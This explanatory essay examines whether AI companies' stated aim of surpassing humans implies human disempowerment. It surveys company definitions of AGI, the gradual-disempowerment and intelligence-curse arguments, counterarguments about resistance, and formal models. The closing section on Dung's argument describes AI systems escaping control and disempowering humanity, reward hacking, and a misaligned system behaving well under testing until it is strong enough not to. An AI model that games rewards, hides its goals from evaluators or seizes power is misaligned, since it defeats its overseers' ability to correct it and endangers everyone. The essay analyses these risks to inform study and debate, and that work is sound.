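# Does AI companies' goal of outperforming humans at everything imply human disempowerment?

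## What AI companies say they are building, and what disempowerment means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest technology companies say they are working towards one or the other. Critics, and some of the people who run those companies, warn that if the companies succeed, firms and governments will have less reason to rely on people, because machines will do most work better, and people may then lose their say over the future. This loss is called human disempowerment. Whether it follows from the companies' goal depends first on what that goal is, and the companies describe it quite differently.

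### What each company has said

The best-known wording comes from a charter published in April 2018 by OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gave itself the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. "Highly autonomous" means that nobody has to steer each step. "Economically valuable" restricts the test to work that somebody would pay for, including physical work such as plumbing. "Most" leaves out some work, and the charter has no rule for measuring how much, whether in tasks, hours or wages. It is also unclear whether "humans" means average workers or the best specialists. The Next Web (2018), in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, summarized the goal as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI has used a similar shorthand itself, describing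 the systems in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as "generally smarter than humans".

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept the company's mission but did not define AGI. It focused instead on who will hold power once superintelligence exists, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) read it as a move away from AGI and towards that question. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. The same post lists three current goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Neither post withdraws the 2018 threshold, and OpenAI is still building machines that could do all the work, even though Altman and Pachocki reject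 handing all of it over to them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" in a personal essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in January in *Country of geniuses in a data center*. Amodei describes a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can do anything that a person can do at a computer, works alone for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The essay is a forecast and a warning, and Amodei does not state a corporate objective in it. But he is forecasting what his own company and its rivals are about to make, possibly within one to two years. Willison's *Questions for Jack Clark* reproduces remarks in which Clark, also of Anthropic, gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the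 date for systems at the level of Nobel laureates.

Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires AI to match humans, while OpenAI's requires AI to outperform them. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, define AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". An earlier definition, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), was broader and covered "most tasks". Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, propose measuring progress by comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. This is a much lower standard than Amodei's comparison with Nobel laureates. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to want more than "most". He told a summit in New Delhi in February that AGI must command the full range of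 cognitive abilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

Meta and Microsoft both talk about superintelligence, and both deny that they mean to replace people. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, written shortly after the Hugging Face security incident of July 2026, predicts that people will soon use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" and that its greatest contribution will be "invention, not automation". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft in November 2025, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AGI is often taken to match people at all tasks and superintelligence to go far beyond them. He rejected this general kind of superintelligence for Microsoft, whose systems would tend to specialise in particular fields, such as medicine, "instead of being designed to beat all humans at all tasks and dominate everything", and would "support and grow human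 roles, not take them away". Suleyman later said that such AI amplifies human potential and does not replace it.

Of the two remaining companies, xAI and the start-up Mechanize, only Mechanize states its goal in terms of human work. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to create a "truth seeking" AI and later merged it with his rocket company SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). Wang and Roulette, in *SpaceX acquires xAI as Elon Musk looks to unify ambitions*, quote his mission for the merged firm as "to understand the Universe and extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, aim at "the full automation of the economy" and give the size of their market as everything that workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Unlike Amodei, they expect most of the value to come from automating ordinary labour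 rather than from geniuses in a data centre. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, described the public reaction.

| Company | How far the stated goal reaches | Physical work | Replacing or assisting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Charter: neither; 2026 statements: assisting |
| Anthropic, in the words of Amodei | Most relevant fields, above the best people | Through robots and equipment | Expects replacement and warns of it |
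| Google DeepMind, in the words of Dragan and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, at human level or above | Outside the definition | Assisting |
| Meta | Beyond human capacity, no limit of field | Not specified | Assisting |
| Microsoft, in the words of Suleyman | Far beyond people, in chosen fields | Not specified | Assisting |
| xAI, as Wang and Roulette quote Musk | Understanding the universe | Not specified | Neither |
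| Mechanize, in the words of Barnett and colleagues | All paid work | Included in the aim; the products train computer work | Replacing |

The last column deserves less weight than it seems to, because a promise to assist people describes how a company hopes customers will use its product, but customers decide how to use it. Amodei acknowledges that a business can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. He expects the market to produce both, so any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both. Microsoft's promise would be a stronger limit if the company kept it, because a specialised system with limited autonomy cannot take over every job, whatever the customer wants.

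The companies' spending and research plans suggest that they are serious about this goal. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026), a critic's essay, says they have spent billions so far and plan to spend hundreds of billions to trillions more. Altman describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". The most concrete sign is that OpenAI is trying to automate AI research, its own profession. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that by its own measurements it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June, Altman and Pachocki were more cautious, saying that by the same date AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction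 of the research alongside people. The target matters outside OpenAI because a system that improves AI could speed up the automation of every other kind of work.

### Outperforming and outcompeting

Critics often condense these statements into the claim that AI companies want to outcompete humans in every domain, a phrase that does not appear in the companies' own definitions. Linch's version, "better than humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks", is closer to them, though he added the military part. An earlier definition of AGI, from 1997, also included military work. It required systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, and is cited by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Journalists also condense the companies' statements. Amodei asked his readers to imagine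 a country of 50 million geniuses, and Fortune reported in a headline that he had predicted every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

Still, the critics' idea has a basis in what AI companies say. Amodei writes that if the present trend continues, AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything", and that it eventually "will be able to do everything". The critics' paraphrase differs mainly in presenting this prediction as a goal.

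A machine outperforms people at a task if it does the task better, whatever the cost, and outcompetes them if buyers choose it for its overall combination of quality, speed and cost. Suppose a lawyer's draft contract is worth $1,000 to a client and costs $400, which leaves the client $600 ahead. If a machine's draft is worth $1,200 but costs $900, the client would be only $300 ahead, so the lawyer gets the job even though the machine outperforms her. A worse machine, whose draft is worth only $800 but costs $10, would leave the client $790 ahead and so outcompete the lawyer, despite writing poorer contracts.

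So the companies could reach their goal while people still find work, and people could also lose their work long before then. Meta argues for the first possibility, saying that computing power will always be finite and that using it for valuable inventions will make more sense than using it to automate existing jobs. Some buyers also specifically want a human. For example, audiences still follow chess grandmasters even though chess engines beat all of them. Amodei agrees that a human touch matters in some jobs, but he doubts there are enough of those jobs to employ nearly everyone.

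Whole firms can also be outcompeted. An employer may care about its staff and never replace any of them, but still lose its customers to a rival with hardly any staff. Amodei expects some of this, with new companies that need little labour displacing large ones that are slow to adopt AI. Workers can then lose their jobs without anyone deciding to replace them, and their employer's good intentions do not help them much.

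### What counts as disempowerment

Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources and influence outcomes. A recession or a coup that collapses within the year does not qualify, because people recover what they lost. People command resources when they own, buy or withhold them, as strikers withhold their labour. They influence outcomes by voting, suing and protesting, and also because officials and employers have to keep them reasonably content.

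Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but lose their share of influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even basic needs. A population that lives comfortably on a monthly payment it cannot increase or defend is relatively disempowered. If the payer loses interest and the money stops, the disempowerment becomes absolute, without any new technology. This is why some critics worry about relative disempowerment even when living standards are high.

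It also matters who loses influence. If most people lose it and a few keep it, perhaps the owners of AI systems or the heads of a government, that is power concentration. If everyone loses it, no human is in charge. This could happen through loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of everyone who is supposed to direct them and nobody can correct them. It could also happen without AI seizing power, if machines replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state until no human can steer society. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it may affect most people or everyone. Amodei's essay mentions disempowerment of humanity by AI, of citizens by their governments through force or coercion, and of ordinary citizens by a small group so rich that it effectively controls policy. Only the first would also disempower the rich and powerful.

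Unemployment differs from disempowerment. Pensioners in a democracy do no paid work, but they can vote, many own their homes, and politicians seek their support, whereas forced labourers work hard and have almost no power. Jobs matter to disempowerment because work gives people bargaining power, and for most people it is the main source. Amodei treats the displacement of workers and the concentration of economic power as separate problems, and a government could solve the first with generous payments without addressing the second.

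Extinction would end human influence, but people could also lose their influence and survive. Linch's argument ends with AI systems that may kill most or all people, deliberately or as a side effect. Finding that outcome far-fetched is not by itself a reason to dismiss disempowerment.

Delegation means leaving decisions, and not only tasks, to AI systems. A board that lets an AI system run a factory has delegated a lot, but it has lost no lasting power if it can still dismiss the system. It begins to lose power when taking the decisions back would ruin the business, or when nobody remains who could make them. OpenAI describes delegation without this loss of power in its own laboratory. Its research staff now use more than three workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but the company writes that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

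### The inference, premise by premise

Between "companies build AI that outperforms people" and "people lose their influence" lie several steps, which critics often run together. Spelled out, the inference has five premises:

1. The companies pursue the goal and meet it.
2. Competition makes firms and states use the better system, where "better" takes quality, speed and cost together.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
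4. Votes and ownership alone will not replace that need.
5. Nobody corrects the course in time.

The people building the technology concede much of this. On competition, Altman and Pachocki write that commercial and national incentives "are hard to escape", and Suleyman sees a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster. On why institutions serve people, Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without ordinary people, and that once they lose that leverage, the unwritten bargain behind democracy may fail.

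Meta rejects the argument's fourth premise. It argues that if everyone has their own superintelligent agent, people will continue to check one another and the institutions above them, so wide access to AI will preserve the checks that used to depend on people being needed. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders place more hope in the fifth premise being false. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, and he proposes progressive taxation among other remedies. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

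The word "partly" in the third premise matters a good deal, because governments that looked after people only because they needed them would stop once the need ended. If law, habit and conviction also lead governments to look after people, some of that care would continue, and the dispute is about how much and for how long.

Even if all five premises hold, they imply only the relative disempowerment of most people, because the owners and officials who direct the machines would keep their power. The conclusion extends to all people only if the systems escape their owners' control or competition forces the owners to hand over their decisions too. Absolute disempowerment would require those who still hold power to stop providing for everyone else. Writers on the subject do not always say which of these conclusions they are arguing for, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

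The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If someone gave each an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. This calculation is crude, partly because the premises are not independent. Very fast progress would make the first more likely and also leave less time for the correction that the fifth rules out. People could also lose their influence in ways that don't require the third premise, such as through a system that escapes control. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how sure one has to be of each premise before calling the conclusion likely.

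### Three senses of "implies"

Whether the companies' goal implies disempowerment depends on what "implies" means. Disempowerment is not a logical consequence of the goal, because there is no contradiction in a world where machines do every task better and people own the machines, direct them and can switch them off. The machines would also be better at gaining power, since "everything" includes politics, persuasion and war, but it does not follow that they would gain it. The premises about competition and institutions are needed to show that they would.

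A more modest claim is that disempowerment is the default outcome, meaning that it will happen unless people take special steps to prevent it. The fifth premise, that nobody corrects the course, then becomes a condition instead of a prediction. If it holds, the other four lead to disempowerment. Someone can accept this claim and still be hopeful if they expect people to correct course. Linch makes a similar claim when he writes that the default result of sharing the world with far more capable beings who want different things is "that you don't get what you want", although his argument depends on AI systems having goals of their own and not on people losing economic leverage.

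Or the goal may be one source of risk among others, making disempowerment more likely without making it the expected result. Amodei's essay fits this reading, since he writes that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". This reading requires the least evidence, because each premise needs only a real chance of being true, but it also settles less, because people often accept risks for the sake of possible benefits. Meta asks, in effect, why developers who expect AI to take most jobs and leave people largely irrelevant are rushing to build it. That question is hard to answer for a developer who thinks disempowerment is the default and doubts that anyone will correct the course. A developer who sees only a risk can answer that the benefits are worth it, but then needs to estimate how large the risk is.

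## The view that people lose influence once they are no longer needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked, because employers, governments and audiences would keep finding good reasons to choose machines. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted a version of the paper later that year. Parts of the idea are older. Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at pursuing whatever it can measure, which could end in a slow catastrophe. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and have no commercial reason to look after people.

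Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their reliance on human work and thought.
3. If they rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
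4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI will be better at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

### Explicit and implicit control

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving money to a cause. They exercise implicit control without having to intend it, because the institution cannot run without them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

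Deliberate control is hard to separate from the implicit control people have because they are needed. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much implicit control matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That may be right, but it also makes the claim hard to check, since nobody knows how well votes, courts and habits would work in such a society.

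The fourth claim explains why obedient AI would not be enough. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it and producers know it is bad, but a producer who makes something better loses views. Giving every producer a perfectly loyal AI system would leave that incentive in place, and the systems would make more effective clickbait. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an essay for *The Guardian*, Duvenaud (2025) thinks people will lose control of civilisation in this way by default if AI and robotics keep improving, even if no machines plot against them.

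### The economy

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for human work for over a century (the labour share), and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People are therefore both the main workforce and the main market, and Kulveit and colleagues think the economy serves people largely for this reason. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to be paid, and because she earns money too. If AI did the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to sell them coffee.

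Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to do the task and to decide what needs doing, which would leave displaced workers without more complex work to move into. They name four incentives that would push firms to replace workers with AI.

Competitive pressure is the most obvious reason for firms to stop relying on people, since a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI-managed firms set the pace, everyone else needs more AI just to keep up, which increases the pressure further. Duvenaud expects that once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that lets a human operate will look reckless, even if its managers care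 about their staff.

AI labour is also easier to scale than human labour. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors will tend to fund businesses that can grow this way.

Governance gaps arise because the law burdens human work more than machine work. Employers must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalent requirements apply to AI systems. Suppose that a clerk and a program do equally good work and each costs $20 an hour before contributions and insurance. If these add a fifth to the clerk's cost, she costs $24 an hour, and the employer has a financial reason to choose the program.

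The last incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before AI performs well. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years has little reason to spend those years learning to read them. If enough students think this way, hospitals will run short of radiologists and need AI, even if the forecast was too optimistic. In a passage of his essay reproduced in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud predicts that companies will likewise freeze hiring while they wait for next year's better AI workers.

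Many economists would object that there is always more useful work to do, so people will always be worth hiring at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he points out that firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it, because the children would be more trouble than they're worth. He thinks the same will eventually be true of adults in a machine-run business. Workers may also get little warning from their wages. In a simple simulation that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, pay rises at first and then collapses before automation is complete.

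People might still live well on dividends or state payments, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would let people keep control. A growing part of the economy might serve purposes that have nothing to do with people. This relative disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities. Duvenaud expects this only after the economy has doubled many times and something basic has become scarce again. Before then, people might have a long period of cheap goods and excellent services in which life seems fine.

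### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread, a little like genes. Until now they have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm that bad ideas can do. Useful ideas, such as recipes, currency or ways of settling a quarrel, helped the groups that adopted them, and so spread. Ideas that ruined the groups that held them tended to disappear with those groups. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, and which no longer exists. (A crusade against them also had a good deal to do with it.)

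AI systems could spread ideas without relying on people to pass them on. An ideology that considers human beings a waste of energy would have trouble recruiting people, but it might not need them if machines write it, pass it on and act on it. Producing content faster could also do damage, even if all of it were still made for human audiences. Societies took decades to learn how to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and they may have less time to learn how to deal with propaganda that adapts to each reader.

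The evidence so far is slight. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, some of which can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Duvenaud mentions that OpenAI gave way to protests when it tried to retire its GPT-4o model, to which many users had grown attached. He admits that this was not disempowerment, since people asked for something and got it. Sydney also spread because people found it entertaining, so neither case involves ideas that spread without human interest.

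The cultural part of the argument is the least developed, and it depends heavily on the economic part. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has replied to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, objects that as long as people do much of the spending, their tastes will shape what AI systems produce. Duvenaud agrees that there would be a market for culture made for people, but expects it to be tiny beside the culture that machines make for one another. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

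### The state

States need people to pay taxes, to fight and to run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need explains much of what modern states do for their citizens, including mass schooling and the vote. Duvenaud gives the example of Prussia, where on one account the government began to educate ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed trained soldiers. The elites did not want an educated population, but they preferred it to losing wars. Duvenaud suggests that if competition forced rulers to share power, it could also push them to take it back once armies no longer need people.

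AI would weaken each kind of dependence. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI-run businesses, a government loses less by neglecting its schools. If machines do the policing and fighting, it no longer has to worry that its own forces will refuse an order or side with a crowd. Duvenaud points out that if a general falsely announces on the radio that he is now president, anyone today can expose him by telephoning a few soldiers. Control of a robot army would depend only on who has the password. Governments also depend on officials, who apply the law with some discretion and can stall. An AI system that does as it is told would not, which is why a government might prefer it.

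Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, though AI systems might draft the laws, advise on which to pass and explain what they mean. Voters could still replace the politicians, but this would have less and less effect on what the government does.

Duvenaud sums up the protection that people have had until now as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". History suggests that it can still get very bad. Duvenaud himself mentions Cambodia, where historians usually estimate that a fifth or more of the population died under the Khmer Rouge, a regime that needed its farmers. Needing people has only weakly limited how badly governments treat them, and law and custom must also explain some of the difference between Cambodia and a modern democracy. The argument is therefore better support for the claim that governments would become more dangerous than for any prediction of how they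 would behave.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion in "The Intelligence Curse", a 2025 series of essays that compares AI to oil. States that live on a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work often invest little in their citizens and give them little say in government, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI could have the same effect in every country, because those who control it would no longer profit from educating ordinary people or keeping them healthy.

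Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rentier states, but their argument differs from Drago and Laine's over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly worry that powerful people will stop needing everyone else, which would disempower most people. Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful may lose control too. Duvenaud says he is less afraid of one party seizing power than of competition forcing whichever party governs to disempower the population. Drago and Laine's remedy is to spread AI widely so that ordinary people remain economically valuable. If competition is the problem, this may only delay disempowerment, because people with good AI tools could still lose out to businesses with no people.

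*Position* (2026) applies the resource curse to tax policy. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. But a state that lives on a token tax depends on AI for its income, as a rentier state depends on oil. The paper also overstates the curse by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Duvenaud describes Saudi Arabia as a place where the well connected get comfortable posts and there is very little room for political disagreement, which is closer to relative disempowerment. He cites Norway as a country that had a strong democratic government and shared its oil wealth well.

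### How economic power and policy feed each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems such as the economy and the state influence each other. Voters might use the state to protect themselves from the economy, but companies can also use their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and AI companies already have reason to lobby against regulation.

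Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers and becomes much more profitable. It spends some of the profit on lobbying against a rule that requires a human supervisor for every ten trucks. The drivers' union would once have fought for the rule, but it has lost most of its members and their fees. The finance ministry is reluctant to upset the company, because the tax it used to collect from drivers' wages now comes from the company's profits. The government repeals the rule, and the company dismisses its supervisors, which leaves it with even more money for the next campaign, although nobody involved set out to disempower anyone.

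State payments would help the drivers, but they would also make them dependent on a government that used to depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it moves the economic problem onto a state that is itself under pressure. Duvenaud expects politics to become harsher, because people who cannot earn more by working can only get ahead by persuading the government to give their group a larger share.

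A loop of this kind can level off instead of running out of control. If a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to automated companies, and the money helps them win another rule worth half as much, then another worth half of that, the total never exceeds $2 billion. If each rule instead helps them win one worth slightly more than the last, the total grows without limit. Kulveit and colleagues show that the loop exists and that AI would probably strengthen it, but they don't estimate by how much, and the case for an irreversible loss depends on that.

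### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the people who would resist. In such scenarios, he writes, the only feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters attacked threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the strike by the Writers Guild of America, which demanded limits on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

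Jedlička's more original point is that people can react to AI before it arrives. If enough people believe superintelligence is close, their response could redirect or even stop its development, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls this a "social singularity". If many people expect AI to disempower them, their reaction might therefore prevent it from doing so.

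Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections, regulation and revolution as forces that push back, and argue that AI weakens each of them, so the charge that they include only reinforcing feedback is not quite fair. They also give reasons why people might see the problem and still fail to coordinate. Limits on AI cost money, and the more they cost, the more companies gain by getting round them. If one country holds back alone, the strongest economies may belong to states whose people have the least influence. Governments may also be able to use AI to detect and prevent protest before it grows.

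Duvenaud adds that understanding a danger is often not enough to avoid it. Many people saw the First World War coming, and companies become more bureaucratic as they age even though everyone knows this happens. His greatest hope is that loyal AI advisers will help people to coordinate, which resembles Meta's argument that personal agents would keep institutions in check. But he doubts that governments would allow citizens an AI system good at organising protests against them.

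These reasons better explain why resistance would fail late than why it would fail early. The Writers Guild had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers, and most workers are still in that position. Duvenaud more or less accepts this when he says people now have plenty of influence but coordinate badly, and later may coordinate well but have little influence left. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on when the backlash comes. Rising wages and cheap goods would delay it, while fear of what is coming could bring it forward, as Jedlička expects.

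A backlash might also make things worse. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30 or 40 per cent of people have no work and plenty of time to protest. Governments can tolerate some disruption today because most people have to be at work in the morning. In that country, the government might crack down, and it would no longer need people to move about freely to keep the economy going. He recalls the Canadian truckers who blockaded the capital during the pandemic and says that in future nobody will have a big truck. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was not convinced. He thought people would still have wealth and every reason to defend their rights, and that competition between countries may not be fierce enough to leave leaders no choice.

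Jedlička concedes that revolts can fail and leave the existing order stronger, and that his historical examples often had short-lived direct effects. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. His criticism therefore counts more against a smooth decline than against disempowerment itself, since ordinary people could also be disempowered by losing a conflict. It also weakens the claim that the loss would be "global and permanent", because the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions and may take different paths. Their ability to stay on different paths depends on how much holding back would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

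### Attempts to model and measure it

Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking things besides the labour share, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They also listed questions that researchers would have to answer before these measurements meant much, such as when helpful assistance becomes harmful replacement. That work is still at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military systems alone, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

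There is now a formal disempowerment index, but it applies to one person who takes advice from an AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines it, in simplified notation, as

D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)]

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment as V(alone) minus E[V(advised)], where V(alone) is how well a person could have done without the adviser and E[V(advised)] is how well they can expect to do after following its advice for a while. Both are judged by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and can now expect 55, the index is 15. A helpful adviser would make it negative. The definition is useful because it separates losing the ability to get what one wants from relying on help. But the model doesn't yet cover changes in a person's goals, which are central to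 the cultural part of the argument and are left to future work. Adding up the scores of a million people also would not show whether they could still win an election or a strike.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) places the effective influence of humanity as a whole on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is conceptual, and choosing which kinds of influence count involves value judgements. It also does not show how influence is divided among people, so it could miss power concentration. The paper helpfully distinguishes having little influence now from being likely to lose it permanently. A society might have a lot of influence now while dismantling everything that would let it regain that influence if it were lost.

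Other papers model particular steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic path as a flowchart from general-purpose AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford to survive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a drift towards a "Hollow Economy", where measured activity booms but human control is only nominal. It also includes forces that could prevent this, such as using AI to give people the practice they used to get as apprentices. Jedlička's complaint that such models omit counterforces therefore does not apply to all of them.

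*The enrichment paradox* (2026) concentrates on skills. It uses two linked equations to describe how able people are and how much they delegate, and simulates 100 people over 200 steps. Beyond a critical threshold, people delegate because they have lost the skill and lose more of it because they delegate, and the model does not recover. The rate of loss is calculated as −ln(1 − decline)/t, so a group that loses 20 per cent of a skill in half a year has a rate of about 0.45 a year. The model shows that a point of no return is possible, but finding out whether real people are near one would take the randomised trials that the paper calls for. People can also lose a skill without losing power, as when a minister who cannot drive has a chauffeur.

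*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, is the closest thing to field data. It looks for "situational disempowerment" in individual conversations and connects this to the larger argument through an intermediate stage, in which people compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the work of teams that use AI is faster or better, it will win customers even if it reflects human values less faithfully. Important work could then drift away from what people want even while people still hold all the jobs.

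## The view that the systems themselves would escape control

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI systems would mostly obey their owners, but other critics doubt this. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it in a system far more capable than its makers. If such a system pursued something its makers had not intended, they would have to outwit a better planner to correct it. The owners could then lose their power along with everyone else.

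The difficulty of controlling AI starts with how developers make it. They adjust billions of numerical settings until a system performs well in training, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and then test it to find out what it does. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

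### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He means that people will no longer be able to determine their own future, much as the future of chimpanzees now depends on what humans want. Extinction is one form of this, and he thinks it the likeliest. His argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity (technical feasibility).
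2. If they can build it, they will (incentives).
3. If they build it, at least one such system will be misaligned (technical difficulty, which incentives make worse).
4. If there are misaligned systems of this kind, at least one will try to disempower humanity (what the system's own goals give it reason to do).
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100 (true almost by definition).

Dung does not think the first premise requires superintelligence. A system that outperforms people in a few fields that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research, might be enough. Its owners could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would never tire and could coordinate almost instantly, and people might voluntarily give it control of important infrastructure. Dung expects larger models to keep getting better, and cites a projection that the computing power available for training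 will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He admits that a nuclear war could prevent this and that today's methods may lack a crucial ingredient. But most of the AI companies are aiming well past his threshold, so if they succeed, the first premise is probably true.

The second premise doesn't require anyone to want a dangerous machine, because companies want the most profitable system and armies want the strongest one, and Dung expects either to be dangerous. New methods are hard to keep secret and computing gets cheaper, so once one company can build AGI, many companies and governments will eventually be able to, and later perhaps small groups of citizens. He considers a ban harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, which need large, visible facilities, contribute little to economic growth and frighten everyone.

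The third premise combines two technical problems. Developers must specify what they want, and the system may neglect anything they leave out. They must also get the system to pursue those goals in situations unlike its training. Present systems sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Dung thinks that more capable systems will be harder to correct, for two reasons. A misaligned system would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so, so good test results would be weak evidence of alignment. Engineers also normally improve their methods by trial and error, but that would not work if the first serious error left nobody able to fix it.

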